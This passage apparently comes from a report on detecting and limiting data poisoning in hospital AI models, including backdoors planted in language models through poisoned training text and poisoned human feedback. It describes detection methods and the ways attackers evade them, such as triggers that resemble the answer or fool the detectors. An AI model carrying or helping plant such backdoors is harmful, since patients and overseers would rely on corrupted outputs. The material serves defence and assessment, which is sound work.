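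Abtahi proposes making such comparisons routine with a framework called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). For a pneumonia model, the hospital would run the current version, the previous two and models from other vendors, and radiologists would review cases where the current version disagrees with the older ones for particular groups of patients. For a clinical language model, doctors would compare answers from several companies' models. Abtahi describes all these configurations as theoretical and "unvalidated", and has not assessed their cost or clinical feasibility. The idea is sensible, but a hospital could not cite MEDLEY in its DPIA as a measure known to work. It would first have to find out how often its own models disagree for harmless reasons.

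### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger. If a small mark makes the model call any X-ray healthy, then a very small change to an image is enough to get the answer "healthy". Other labels should need a larger change. For each label t, the software searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of the pattern covers each pixel:

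minimise: error(t, f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ)) + λ × |m|

Here x is a clean image, f is the model, and the first term is small when the model gives the altered image the label t. The second term is the size of the mask, and λ sets how much size matters. The software adjusts λ so that the pattern works on more than 99 per cent of the clean images, then compares the sizes for all the labels:

anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × median deviation from that median)

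Suppose a skin model has seven possible diagnoses, and the smallest patterns cover 380, 390, 400, 410, 420, 430 and 40 pixels. The median is 400 and the median deviation is 20. The last pattern is 360 pixels below the median, so its label has an index of 360 ÷ 29.7, or about 12. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its pattern is unusually small and its index is above 2.

In the tests, all six models with backdoors scored above 3 and all the clean models scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 labels that the attacker had not targeted in the model with 1,283 faces. In four of the models with backdoors, the reconstructed trigger was in the same place as the real one and looked roughly similar. In the other two it was in a different place and much smaller, though it still worked. An engineer who reconstructs a trigger therefore can't assume that the attacker used exactly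 that mark.

The full search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 faces, and a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours. For some larger models, the full search could take 17 days, which is too long if the model is retrained weekly.

The anomaly index doesn't work for a model with only two labels, such as the hospital's. With two sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so both always score 0.67. The hospital could still run the search, but it would have to compare the sizes with those from models it knew to be clean.

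Wang and colleagues also poisoned 10 to 20 per cent of the training images. Later tests with fewer poisoned images, and with triggers that don't resemble a small patch, gave worse results.

### Removing a label's usual features from the search

A label can look suspicious even when the model is clean. If pneumonia has very distinctive features on an X-ray, a small pattern that imitates them may be enough to make a clean model answer "pneumonia". Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) address this in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Their method, CSO, searches for an input that gets the label without having the features usual for that label. They presented it at a conference in July 2026.

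A simple linear classifier illustrates how testing can reveal a poisoned label. Its weights for each label are a combination of the training records with that label, so an input at right angles to all those records scores zero for that label. If an attacker has added records with a trigger to one label, the weights for that label also include part of the trigger. An input can then be at right angles to every genuine record of that label and still get a positive score, which makes the label stand out from the others.

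Neural networks are not this simple, so the researchers use a penalty instead of a strict rule. They first use about ten clean images per label to learn which of the network's internal features matter for that label. In the best version of the method, the software then searches for an input z that minimises:

−(score for t − highest score for any other label) + λ × C(z)

C(z) measures how closely the network's internal representation of z resembles its representation of clean images with label t. The first part, without the penalty, is an older detector called MMBD. The software flags the model if one label still has an unusually large margin over the others.

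Yang and colleagues trained ten clean models and ten with each type of backdoor on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, and ran each detector five times per model. For each attack, they used the lowest poisoning rate at which it still worked well. The table shows how often three detectors were right. A result for a backdoored model counted as right only if the detector both found the backdoor and identified the attacker's label.

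| Model tested | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 72% | 86% | 96% |
| Patch trigger that works on every class | 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 92% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 0% | 30% | 76% |
| Patch trigger that works on one class | 0.1% | 94% | 66% | 96% |
| The same, with some triggered images labelled correctly | 0.2% | 48% | 40% | 70% |

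A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent is 50 images here and would be 80 in the hospital's collection. CSO therefore detected some backdoors at a scale that a single dishonest clinic could manage. But an attacker can easily make detection harder, as the last row shows. If they add the trigger to correctly labelled images of other classes, the model learns to ignore it in those classes, and CSO then missed 30 per cent of the backdoors. Against WaNet, another attack that works on only one class, CSO was right 20 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent.

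CSO wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the clean models in this test and 12 to 14 per cent on two other sets of images. If one in every 100 models that hospitals test had a backdoor like the one in the second row, only about 19 per cent of flagged models would have one, even at the 4 per cent false-alarm rate. A flag is therefore a reason to delay release and investigate further.

The method also has to suit the attack. For the hidden class of aeroplanes, the researchers adapted CSO to suppress the features of every known class at once. The adapted version had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.60 for Neural Cleanse. An AUC of 1 means a method separates attacked models from clean ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

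### Language models

A trigger for a language model is a word or phrase, so the software can't adjust it gradually the way it adjusts the colour of a pixel. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CSO to language models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as one a hospital might use to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "not urgent".

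In one example, the attacker made a model call any film review positive if the phrase "Tell me seriously" followed it. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the negative reviews gave the attack a success rate of 100 per cent. When the researchers ranked single words by how strongly they pushed the model towards "positive", words such as "effective" and "adept" came first and "seriously" came 830th. The CSO penalty lowered the rank of words that resemble ordinary praise, which moved "seriously" up to second.

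In a test on questions sorted into seven topics, the version that searches through actual words found 38 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. For the models with the three-word trigger, it recovered 55 of the 60 trigger words. However, this search took more than 23 hours for a small model. A faster version took 20 minutes and found 35 of the 40 backdoored models, but it wrongly flagged two clean ones and doesn't recover the trigger.

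The attacker can defeat both versions by choosing a trigger that resembles the answer. Neither version detected any of the ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". This trigger had drawbacks for the attacker, because other words of praise often set off the backdoor too, and a simple filter for out-of-place words found the trigger in the reviews.

Li and colleagues leave models that write free text, such as clinical assistants, to future work. Auditors can instead question such models or examine their conversations. Draganov and colleagues found that these audits sometimes caught simple poisoning but did substantially worse on models with backdoors.

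### Screening inputs and outputs during use

A hospital that can't inspect a model's parameters may still be able to notice the trigger when somebody uses it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each new image with other, clean images and gives the blends to the model. A strong trigger overrides everything else in an image, so if the new image contains one, the model should keep giving the attacker's label. If the image is clean, the answers should vary with what was blended in.

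The software measures this variation as entropy, averaged over N blended images:

H = −(1/N) × Σ Σ y × log₂ y

The sums run over the blended images and the possible labels, and y is the probability the model assigns to a label. A blend to which the model assigns a 50 per cent probability of pneumonia contributes 1 bit, while one to which it assigns a 99 per cent probability of being healthy contributes 0.08. An unusually low H suggests a trigger. The hospital can set the threshold using clean images alone, for example so that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of them.

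At that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in three tests on photographs and traffic signs. In two tests on handwritten digits, it missed none with one trigger and 1.85 per cent with the other. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds per image. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP can fail if the trigger works only on certain classes. An attacker who wants a skin model to misread only melanomas could use such a trigger. STRIP is also of little use before release, because the hospital has no triggered images to run it on.

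A model's answers can also be screened for false statements. Alber and colleagues, who planted vaccine misinformation in a language model's training data, proposed software for screening medical answers. It picks out each medical claim, such as that a drug treats a disease, and looks for it in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. It flags claims it can't match. The method caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent.

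F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, so these figures imply that about 80 per cent of the flags were correct. That share would be lower in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The method treats planted misinformation and false claims that arise without poisoning alike. But a general database can't show whether a statement about one patient is true, such as that she has no allergy to penicillin, and the method doesn't apply to the X-ray model.

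### Tracing a failure back to the records

Once a hospital knows that an attack has succeeded, the search for poisoned records becomes much easier, because it has an example of what they did. In 2022, Shawn Shan, who had also led the work on Fawkes, and other researchers described a method for this in *Poison Forensics*. The investigator starts with one confirmed failure, such as an X-ray of pneumonia that the model called healthy because of a mark in the margin. The method then proceeds roughly as follows:

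1. It groups the training records by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. It makes the model approximately forget one group, without training it again from the beginning.
3. If the model still makes the same mistake, the forgotten group probably wasn't responsible, and the method clears it.
4. It divides the remaining records into smaller groups and repeats the process until only the suspects are left.

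Across six types of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4 per cent of the records the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned records. If it worked as well on 250 poisoned X-rays among 80,000, it would find about 242 of them and wrongly flag about four genuine ones. The hospital would need to have kept the training set, and somebody would have to recognise that an attack had caused the missed pneumonia, by which time a patient may already have gone without treatment.

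Later methods estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular answer. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, needs only a handful of trained models, while earlier methods of similar accuracy needed thousands. In the same year, researchers at the AI company Anthropic estimated the influence of training text on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. These methods rank the records by estimated influence, and genuine records that closely resemble the case may come first. They can also understate the role of poisoned records that work as a group, as can RONI, which tests records one at a time.

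### Limiting the damage without finding the poison

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, first published in 2020, Levine and Feizi limit the effect of poisoned records instead of looking for them. The hospital would divide its 80,000 X-rays among 50 models, about 1,600 each, and use the answer that most of the models give. A hash of each image decides which model receives it, so adding one image doesn't move any of the others and can change at most one model's vote.

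If the first answer gets a votes and the runner-up gets b, the number of added records that certainly cannot change the result is:

(a − b − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

Suppose the models vote 40 to 10 for "pneumonia". The formula gives 14. Even if 14 added images each switched one vote, "pneumonia" would still win by 26 to 24, but 15 could produce a tie. The guarantee holds whichever images the attacker adds. It covers only seven edited images, because an edit can change an image's hash and move it from one model's training data to another's, affecting both models.

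Each model learns from very little data, which makes the vote less accurate. On the set of 50,000 small photographs, the vote was right about 70 per cent of the time with 50 models and about 56 per cent with 250. A single network trained on the whole set usually exceeds 90 per cent. With 50 models, the vote on half of the test photographs was guaranteed to withstand at least nine added images. A variant that protects only against changed labels can first learn from all the images without their labels, and its accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent.

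Losing 20 percentage points of accuracy would probably harm more patients than the attack the hospital was trying to prevent. Patients with rare diseases would suffer most, because if the collection contained 30 images of a disease, about half of the 50 models would be trained without any of them. A guarantee against 14 poisoned images would cover the handful of copies that can cause a targeted error, but it would not protect against an insider who adds 250.

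### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that a dishonest company that trains a model can give it a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. Each of the paper's two main constructions depends on a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

In the first, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can change a few details of an X-ray so that they form a valid signature for the rest of the image, and the model then gives the company's chosen answer. A tester who can only submit images and read the answers would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. But someone who can read the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures.

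The second construction withstands even that inspection, but it applies only to certain simple types of model, which start from a layer of random numbers. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the model normally on clean data. A tester with all the parameters and the complete training set could still find nothing, because telling these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. This problem is related to those behind some encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

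Both constructions require control of the training process, because the company has to add the signature check or choose the random numbers. A clinic that only sends images to the hospital can do neither, so the theorem doesn't show that poisoned records can plant an undetectable backdoor. For an attacker who only supplies data, the more relevant limit is Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that a planted pattern can look exactly like a natural one.

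The theorem matters more for a hospital that buys its model or pays another company to train it. Neural Cleanse, CSO and similar tests may catch a careless or less skilled attacker, but they cannot prove that a dishonest supplier left the model clean. The hospital would need evidence about the training itself. For instance, it could choose the random numbers used in training and have someone it trusts repeat the training to check that the result is the same.

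## Whether privacy safeguards make poisoning harder to detect

Most checks for poisoning need information that data protection law encourages a hospital to restrict. The hospital can trace false labels to one clinic only if it recorded where each X-ray came from, and it can notice that several hundred patients told the same story only if somebody compares their notes. Abtahi argues that the GDPR and HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, create blind spots that attackers can exploit. If so, the rules a privacy team enforces may make it harder for that team to check for poisoning.

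### Eight hypothetical attacks on health care

Abtahi applies findings from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 to eight hypothetical attacks. The table gives the paper's estimate of how long each attack would go unnoticed and its rating of the evidence. "Medium" means studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means the scenario is an uncertain extrapolation. No scenario has the top rating, which requires direct support from research relevant to health care.

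| Target | What the attacker does | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | Adds 250 to 300 images during routine collection | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Submits 100 to 200 biased ratings | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
| Operating theatre scheduling | Submits fake feedback | 3 to 6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained jointly by 20 to 50 institutions | Sends corrupt updates from one of them | More than a year | Medium |
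| Every model trained on a health system's notes | Sends fake patients to appointments | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Alters 500 to 1,000 past records | 3 to 5 years | Low |
| Intensive care triage in a crisis | Alters 300 to 500 past records | More than a year | Low |
| Foundation model used by 50 to 200 institutions | Poisons 1,000 to 2,000 samples at the supplier | More than a year | Medium |

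The abstract gives 6 to 12 months as the common delay, but only two of the eight scenarios have that estimate. All the delays are expert judgements rather than measurements, so they do not show how quickly a hospital would notice an attack.

Abtahi gave priority to papers that reported reproducible attacks with numerical results, so the 41 studies can show that poisoning is possible but provide little evidence of how often it fails.

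### The success rates and their sources

According to Abtahi, attacks with 100 to 500 poisoned samples typically succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The paper gives figures for each type of model and cites a study for each figure, but several of those studies tested something else.

Abtahi reports that poisoning attacks on language models that write clinical notes have success rates of 60 to 80 per cent with 250 to 500 samples, citing *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). That study used public tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. After training on 100 wrongly labelled examples, its model misclassified 92.8 per cent of negative texts that mentioned the trigger, "James Bond". With correctly labelled examples, the rate was 55.6 per cent for 100 and 77.6 per cent for 400. Abtahi's range is therefore plausible for simple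 classification, but the study did not test clinical notes or federated learning, for which Abtahi also cites it.

Abtahi, citing *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), says that poisoning less than 1 per cent of human ratings is enough to plant a backdoor. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers during further training. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the ratings, or 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75 to 44 per cent when the trigger was present. But getting the backdoor into the finished language model required poisoning about 5 per cent of the ratings, or more than 2,000. A smaller share was enough if training lasted longer or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic.

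The figures for medical images have weaker support. For the most common type of image model, Abtahi cites a journal version of *BadNets* (2017), whose experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs. When the researchers varied the share of poisoned digits, the attack worked at 10 per cent, which is thousands of images. For vision transformers, a newer type, Abtahi cites *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), in which Liu, Ma and colleagues retrained finished networks of older types to respond to a trigger, without using the original training data.

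That attack requires control of the model, which the hospital insiders Abtahi describes do not have. The figure for scheduling software has the same problem, because it comes from *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), which assumes that the attacker has broken into the computer doing the training.

A DPIA should not cite Abtahi's percentages as measured risks to a hospital's model. Souly and colleagues' experiments with 250 documents better support the general claim that a few hundred records can be enough to poison a model, though they tested only a simple backdoor in text.

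### Fake patients and the law

Privacy law matters most in the fake-patient scenario. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to make appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months. Each describes unusual heart symptoms, plays them down as stress, and uses a set phrase, such as one saying the symptoms started after a change of diet. An AI scribe, software that turns consultations into notes, records all this accurately. When the health system retrains its models on these notes, the models learn to treat such symptoms as harmless.

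Abtahi estimates that recruitment would cost 20,000 to 200,000 dollars. The scheme would be hard to keep secret, since any recruit could expose it, and Abtahi knows of no precedent. In Karolinska Institutet's interview, he said the example is valuable because it shows how poison can arrive through trusted documentation without anyone breaking into a system.

Checking hashes and access logs would reveal nothing wrong, because real people attended real appointments and nobody altered the notes. Their bills would be accurate too. The evidence can be found only by comparing many patients' notes, and Abtahi argues that privacy law restricts this comparison. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, a November 2025 preprint by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, went further and claimed that privacy regulations "prevent" the necessary analysis. The journal version calls the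 difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

The text of the two laws supports the milder wording.

| Rule | What it means for a search across patients | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 6(1)(f) | An organisation may process personal data for a legitimate interest that people's own interests do not outweigh | Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks |
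| GDPR Recital 49 | Network and information security counts as a legitimate interest | The processing must be strictly necessary and proportionate |
| GDPR Article 9(2)(h) and (i) | An organisation may use health data to manage health services, or to ensure safe care and medical devices in the public interest | It usually needs a basis in EU or national law, and confidentiality duties apply |
| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.501 and 164.506 | A provider may use records without patients' authorisation for "health care operations", which include quality assessment and fraud detection | It may use only the minimum necessary, and sharing with other providers is more restricted |

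Article 9 of the GDPR is the main difficulty in Europe. Processing health data requires one of its exceptions as well as a legal basis under Article 6, and none of the exceptions covers security in general. A private hospital could argue that the search protects its systems and therefore meets Article 6(1)(f), but it would still need a national law that covers the search, either on managing health services or on the safety of care. A public hospital would probably rely on its public task or on its legal duty to keep data secure. Recital 49 also fits hacking better than a patient lying to a doctor, though Recital 47 separately recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest.

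Abtahi also says that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis that has legal or similarly significant effects. This overstates Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and allows some exceptions without consent. Article 22 probably does not apply if the software only flags notes for a person to review before training. It would matter if the software automatically refused appointments to people it suspected. The anti-discrimination laws that Abtahi cites are also less of an obstacle than they seem, because the hospital can keep a suspicious note out of the training set and still treat the patient.

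The search can begin without anyone reading patients' files. The hospital's software could count how often each phrase appears in heart patients' notes each quarter and report only the totals. If a phrase that normally appears 20 times appears 150 times, an analyst could ask to see those 150 notes. The increase might have an innocent cause, such as a popular new diet. Recruits who varied their wording would be harder to find.

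The legal difficulties increase when the recruits visit several independent hospitals, because each hospital would have to share information about its patients. The hospitals could first compare how often each phrase appears in their records, although a count of one or two might still identify somebody. In practice, institutions' caution may be a bigger obstacle to these searches than the law. Abtahi, citing earlier work, says that most US institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because of the compliance risk. A DPIA that sets out the purpose, legal basis and limits of such a search could make staff more willing to run it.

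### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Abtahi gives the example of 50 institutions that train a model by federated learning, sharing model updates instead of records. Each has 20,000 records, and at one institution 250 of them are poisoned. These make up 0.025 per cent of all the data but 1.25 per cent of that institution's own. Federated learning doesn't prevent that institution from inspecting its records and finding the poisoned ones. The other 49 cannot inspect them, which matters most if the institution itself is dishonest.

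The central server that combines the updates could look for unusual ones, but updates can reveal information about patients. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the total. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to change one parameter by 0.2, 0.3 and 4.0, and C is the attacker. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts:

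- **A sends:** 0.2 + 7 + 2 = 9.2
- **B sends:** 0.3 − 7 + 5 = −1.7
- **C sends:** 4.0 − 2 − 5 = −3.0

The random numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct total, 4.5, and an average of 1.5. It cannot detect that almost all of the change came from C. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so each hospital's submission looks completely random.

Robust aggregation limits the effect of outliers. The simplest method takes the median instead of the average. Here the median is 0.3, so C's update hardly matters. Another method, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. These methods assume that most participants are honest and that honest updates look alike. A children's hospital may send unusual updates for good reasons, and discarding them could make the model worse for children. An attacker can also keep each update within the normal range, which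 Abtahi considers a serious weakness of these defences.

The two protections conflict because the server normally needs to see the individual updates to calculate a median. One solution is for each hospital to prove that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update. *RoFL* (Lycklama et al., 2023) does this with a cryptographic method called zero-knowledge proofs. With a limit of 1, C could raise the total to at most 1.5, for an average of 0.5. Another solution is to combine updates securely within small groups and take the median of the groups' averages. With 50 hospitals in ten groups of five, one attacker can corrupt only one group's average, but the server learns more about each group than it would from a single total.

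Neither solution finds the poisoned records. A size limit may let through a backdoor that the attacker builds up over many rounds of small updates. If an honest hospital trains on images that a clerk has poisoned, its update may also look normal. The hospital therefore still has to check its own records, and the group has to test the finished model.

Abtahi expects these problems to affect the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing and reusing health data across 27 countries. Abtahi warns that three to five compromised national systems could poison jointly trained models if robust aggregation isn't mandatory. Taking the median of the countries' updates would keep the result within the range of the honest ones even if five of the 27 were corrupt, though that range might be wide. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, so it could still require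 robust aggregation.

### Users who randomise their own answers

Some organisations collect sensitive answers without learning what any individual said. Suppose a health app asks its users whether they have ever had treatment for depression. Each phone sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. This is local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds the randomness before sending anything. The privacy level ε determines p:

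p = e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

A smaller ε gives more privacy, because the answer is closer to a coin toss. To estimate how many users had treatment, the company gives each reported "yes" a weight a and each reported "no" a weight b. It chooses the weights so that a person whose true answer is "yes" counts as 1 on average, and a person whose true answer is "no" counts as 0:

- **True answer "yes":** p × a + (1 − p) × b = 1
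- **True answer "no":** (1 − p) × a + p × b = 0

Solving these equations gives a = p ÷ (2p − 1) = e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1) and b = −1 ÷ (e^ε − 1).

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the phone sends the true answer | 73% | 52.5% |
| Weight of a reported "yes" | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Weight of a reported "no" | −0.6 | −9.5 |

Honest users sometimes send a "yes" and sometimes a "no", so the large weights balance out. An attacker's fake accounts can skip the randomisation and always send "yes". Each fake "yes" then counts as 1.6 people at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1, compared with one person without randomisation.

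The randomness also helps hide the attack. With 10,000 honest users and ε = 0.1, the company's estimate typically differs from the truth by about 1,000 people. One hundred fake accounts would add about 1,050 to the estimate, which is hard to distinguish from the normal error. With a million users and 10,000 fake accounts, the normal error is about 10,000 and the fake accounts add about 105,000. The company might notice such a jump if it had an earlier estimate to compare it with, but it could not identify the fake accounts from one answer per account.

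Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2021) that this weakness is general. When privacy is strong or there are many possible answers, an attacker who controls a small share of users can completely obscure the true distribution if each user sends a single message. Cao, Jia and Gong studied fake users who make chosen items look more popular than they are in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019). *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites later attacks on similar systems for other kinds of data, including graphs and frequent combinations of items.

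Weakening the privacy protection does not always help. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on estimates of averages and variances that work better when ε is large. The paper also cites a more promising defence, which requires each device to prove that it performed the randomisation correctly. An attacker could still submit false answers through fake accounts, but in the depression survey each fake account would then count as only one person on average. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites another method, LDPRecover, which tries to correct the final estimate. The company can also make fake accounts harder to create, but checking users' identities means collecting more personal data.

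### Differential privacy during training

Differential privacy can instead help protect against poisoning when the hospital collects the original records and adds randomness only during training. Staff can still inspect every X-ray, and the usual training method limits each one's effect on the model by capping its contribution to each parameter update, then adding random noise.

The guarantee covers any possible result of training, such as a model that calls a particular patient's X-ray healthy. In its simplest form, adding one record can multiply the probability of that result by at most e^ε. A second record can multiply it by e^ε again, so for k added records:

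probability with k poisoned records ≤ e^(k × ε) × probability without them

With ε = 0.01 and ten poisoned records, the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.1. If the unpoisoned model had a 1 per cent chance of calling the X-ray healthy, the attacker could raise it to at most about 1.1 per cent. With 250 records, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12, so the chance could rise to at most about 12 per cent. A real attack might achieve much less. The limits hold even if nobody detects the poison, and however carefully the attacker chooses the records. If the attacker edits records instead of adding them, each edit counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

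Ma, Zhu and Hsu reached a similar conclusion in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). Private training resists attacks with few poisoned records, but the protection weakens as the number grows. It also depends heavily on ε, and a value of 0.01 is far stricter than most developers choose. At ε = 1, the factor for ten records is about 22,000, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on even a small attack.

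Strict differential privacy has a downside for patients because it limits the influence of genuine records too. A model that 250 poisoned X-rays can barely influence will also learn little from 250 genuine X-rays of a rare disease. A hospital might accept a weaker privacy guarantee to avoid this. If its DPIA then presents differential privacy as protection against poisoning, it should state the value of ε and the number of poisoned records it assumes.

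### Deleted logs and source records

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A hospital that applies these principles without considering poisoning may delete the evidence it would need after an attack. If it keeps edit logs for six months and discovers false labels nine months after someone changed them, it can no longer tell who did it. The logs are personal data about staff, so the hospital cannot keep them indefinitely just in case.

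However, the GDPR sets no fixed period for such logs. The hospital could use Abtahi's estimates to justify keeping them for 12 or 18 months, with access limited to investigations. It can also leave out patients' names, because each image's hash and a code for its source are enough to connect a batch of images with a clinic. Staff could still find 40 records from the same person if the hospital replaced each name with a consistent code, but not if it removed every link between records.

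Deleting the training set creates a larger problem, because the hospital then cannot use the method in *Poison Forensics* to trace a confirmed failure, or retrain the model without a suspect clinic's images. It therefore has to weigh the risk of keeping thousands of patients' images against the ability to investigate and repair the model.

### Deletion requests that activate poison

People can ask an organisation to erase their personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR, with exceptions that include some public health purposes and scientific research. Di and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Poison* how an attacker could use such requests. The attacker submits poisoned records along with camouflage records that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks for the camouflage to be deleted and the developer retrains the model without it. The poison then takes effect.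 In experiments on standard photograph datasets, the attack made models misclassify a chosen image even though every added record had a correct label.

The model that labels an X-ray by a vote among its five closest matches illustrates this. The attacker targets one X-ray that shows pneumonia and adds three similar poisoned images, falsely labelled "healthy". The attacker also adds three even closer images labelled "pneumonia" as camouflage. The five closest matches are then the three camouflage images and two of the poisoned ones, so "pneumonia" wins three to two. After the hospital deletes the camouflage, all three poisoned images are among the five closest matches, and "healthy" wins by at least three to two.

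A test before the deletion would find nothing wrong with the model's answer. The hospital cannot refuse a valid deletion request merely because it might activate an attack. It can test the model again after retraining, but the tests may miss the change unless they include the targeted X-ray or a similar one.

The hospital can also keep a minimal record of each deletion, such as the date, the number of images and a code for their source. If several deletions involve images from the same source, staff can examine that source's remaining images before retraining. Accomplices who submitted the poison and the camouflage under different names would be harder to connect.

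## Dividing the check between privacy and security staff

A privacy assessment makes someone responsible before a project starts, but only engineers can examine each batch of records as it arrives. A third position in the dispute is therefore to divide the work. The assessment records the risk of poisoning, who is responsible for it and what evidence that person must see. Engineers and security staff run the checks and report back.

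### Official support for a divided check

The closest official model is CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026), a separate security sheet that accompanies its guidance on DPIAs and starts from Article 32 of the GDPR, the security rule. CNIL wants developers to combine an ordinary security analysis, which covers matters such as backups and software updates, with an analysis of the risks specific to AI and large training sets. It also recommends a DPIA to bring all the risks and measures together.

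The sheet recommends checks on the data themselves, which the DPIA guidance does not. It advises developers to verify how reliable each source and its labels are, both at collection and later if the data may have changed. It also advises them to check the integrity of records and labels regularly to detect problems such as attempted poisoning, to log changes to the dataset, and to record which version each model was trained on.

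CNIL suggests active learning for the integrity checks. In this method, software typically selects the records on which a model's predictions have the lowest confidence, and a person checks them. This could miss a backdoor, because a model that has learned a trigger may make high-confidence predictions on the records that contain it.

CNIL recommends a development team with mixed skills and leaves the controller to choose measures that suit its own risks, but it does not say which staff should do what. Dividing the check between privacy and security staff is therefore one interpretation of CNIL's sheet. CNIL considers the most likely risks today to be in other parts of an AI system, such as backups and interfaces, so security staff who followed its advice would not spend most of their time on poisoning.

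An older self-assessment guide, CNIL's *Securing the processing* (2022), asks what measures, if any, an organisation has taken against data poisoning. It also asks whether tests of each change are automatic and binding, and whether staff can quickly return to the last working version. Binding tests are useful because a failed test blocks the release even when staff are busy. But CNIL does not collect the answers, so nobody outside the organisation checks them.

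Privacy and security staff can divide the check under the European draft form. The notes to EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) allow the controller to link its action plan to outside documents, and advise keeping very detailed inventories in separate technical files. The DPIA can therefore list each test and its required result, while the engineers keep the full results. Each link should lead to a dated report that nobody can overwrite, so that the hospital can later show what its managing director relied on.

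### An example: predicting readmissions

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. Nurses phone the patients with the highest predicted risk. The training set covers the hospital's last 60,000 discharges. Each record lists the patient's age, diagnoses, medicines and district, and is labelled "readmitted" or "not readmitted". A contractor's staff enter the diagnoses and labels. Every quarter, the hospital replaces the oldest 5,000 discharges with 5,000 new ones and retrains the model.

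The DPIA's entry on poisoning might look like this, with likelihood and severity on scales of 1 to 4:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone changes "readmitted" to "not readmitted" on past records, and the model underestimates the risk for similar patients |
| Source | The 14 people who can edit labels, most of them at the contractor, or an intruder using one of their accounts |
| People affected | Patients who go home after the next retraining, and patients whose records someone alters |
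| Likelihood | 2: no known attempt, but 14 people could do it |
| Severity | 4: a patient who gets no call could become seriously ill or die |
| Measures | Three tests every quarter, and a copy of each quarter's training set kept for 18 months |
| Owner | The medical director, who approves each new version |
| Evidence | A dated test report from the lead engineer, linked to the DPIA |

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a score of 8 out of 16. If the tests work, they reduce the likelihood to 1 and the score to 4. They don't change the severity, because a poisoned model that got past them would be just as dangerous.

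### The tests and the events that reopen the assessment

The lead engineer's team would run these tests every quarter:

1. **Old records:** before training, software recalculates the hashes of the 55,000 records kept from the previous quarter. Any unexplained mismatch stops the training.
2. **New labels:** the software works out the 5,000 new labels again from the admissions log, a separate system that the contractor's staff cannot edit. The hospital expects about ten mismatches a quarter, for example because a patient has two record numbers. More than 25 in total, or more than five from one ward or one member of staff, stop the training.
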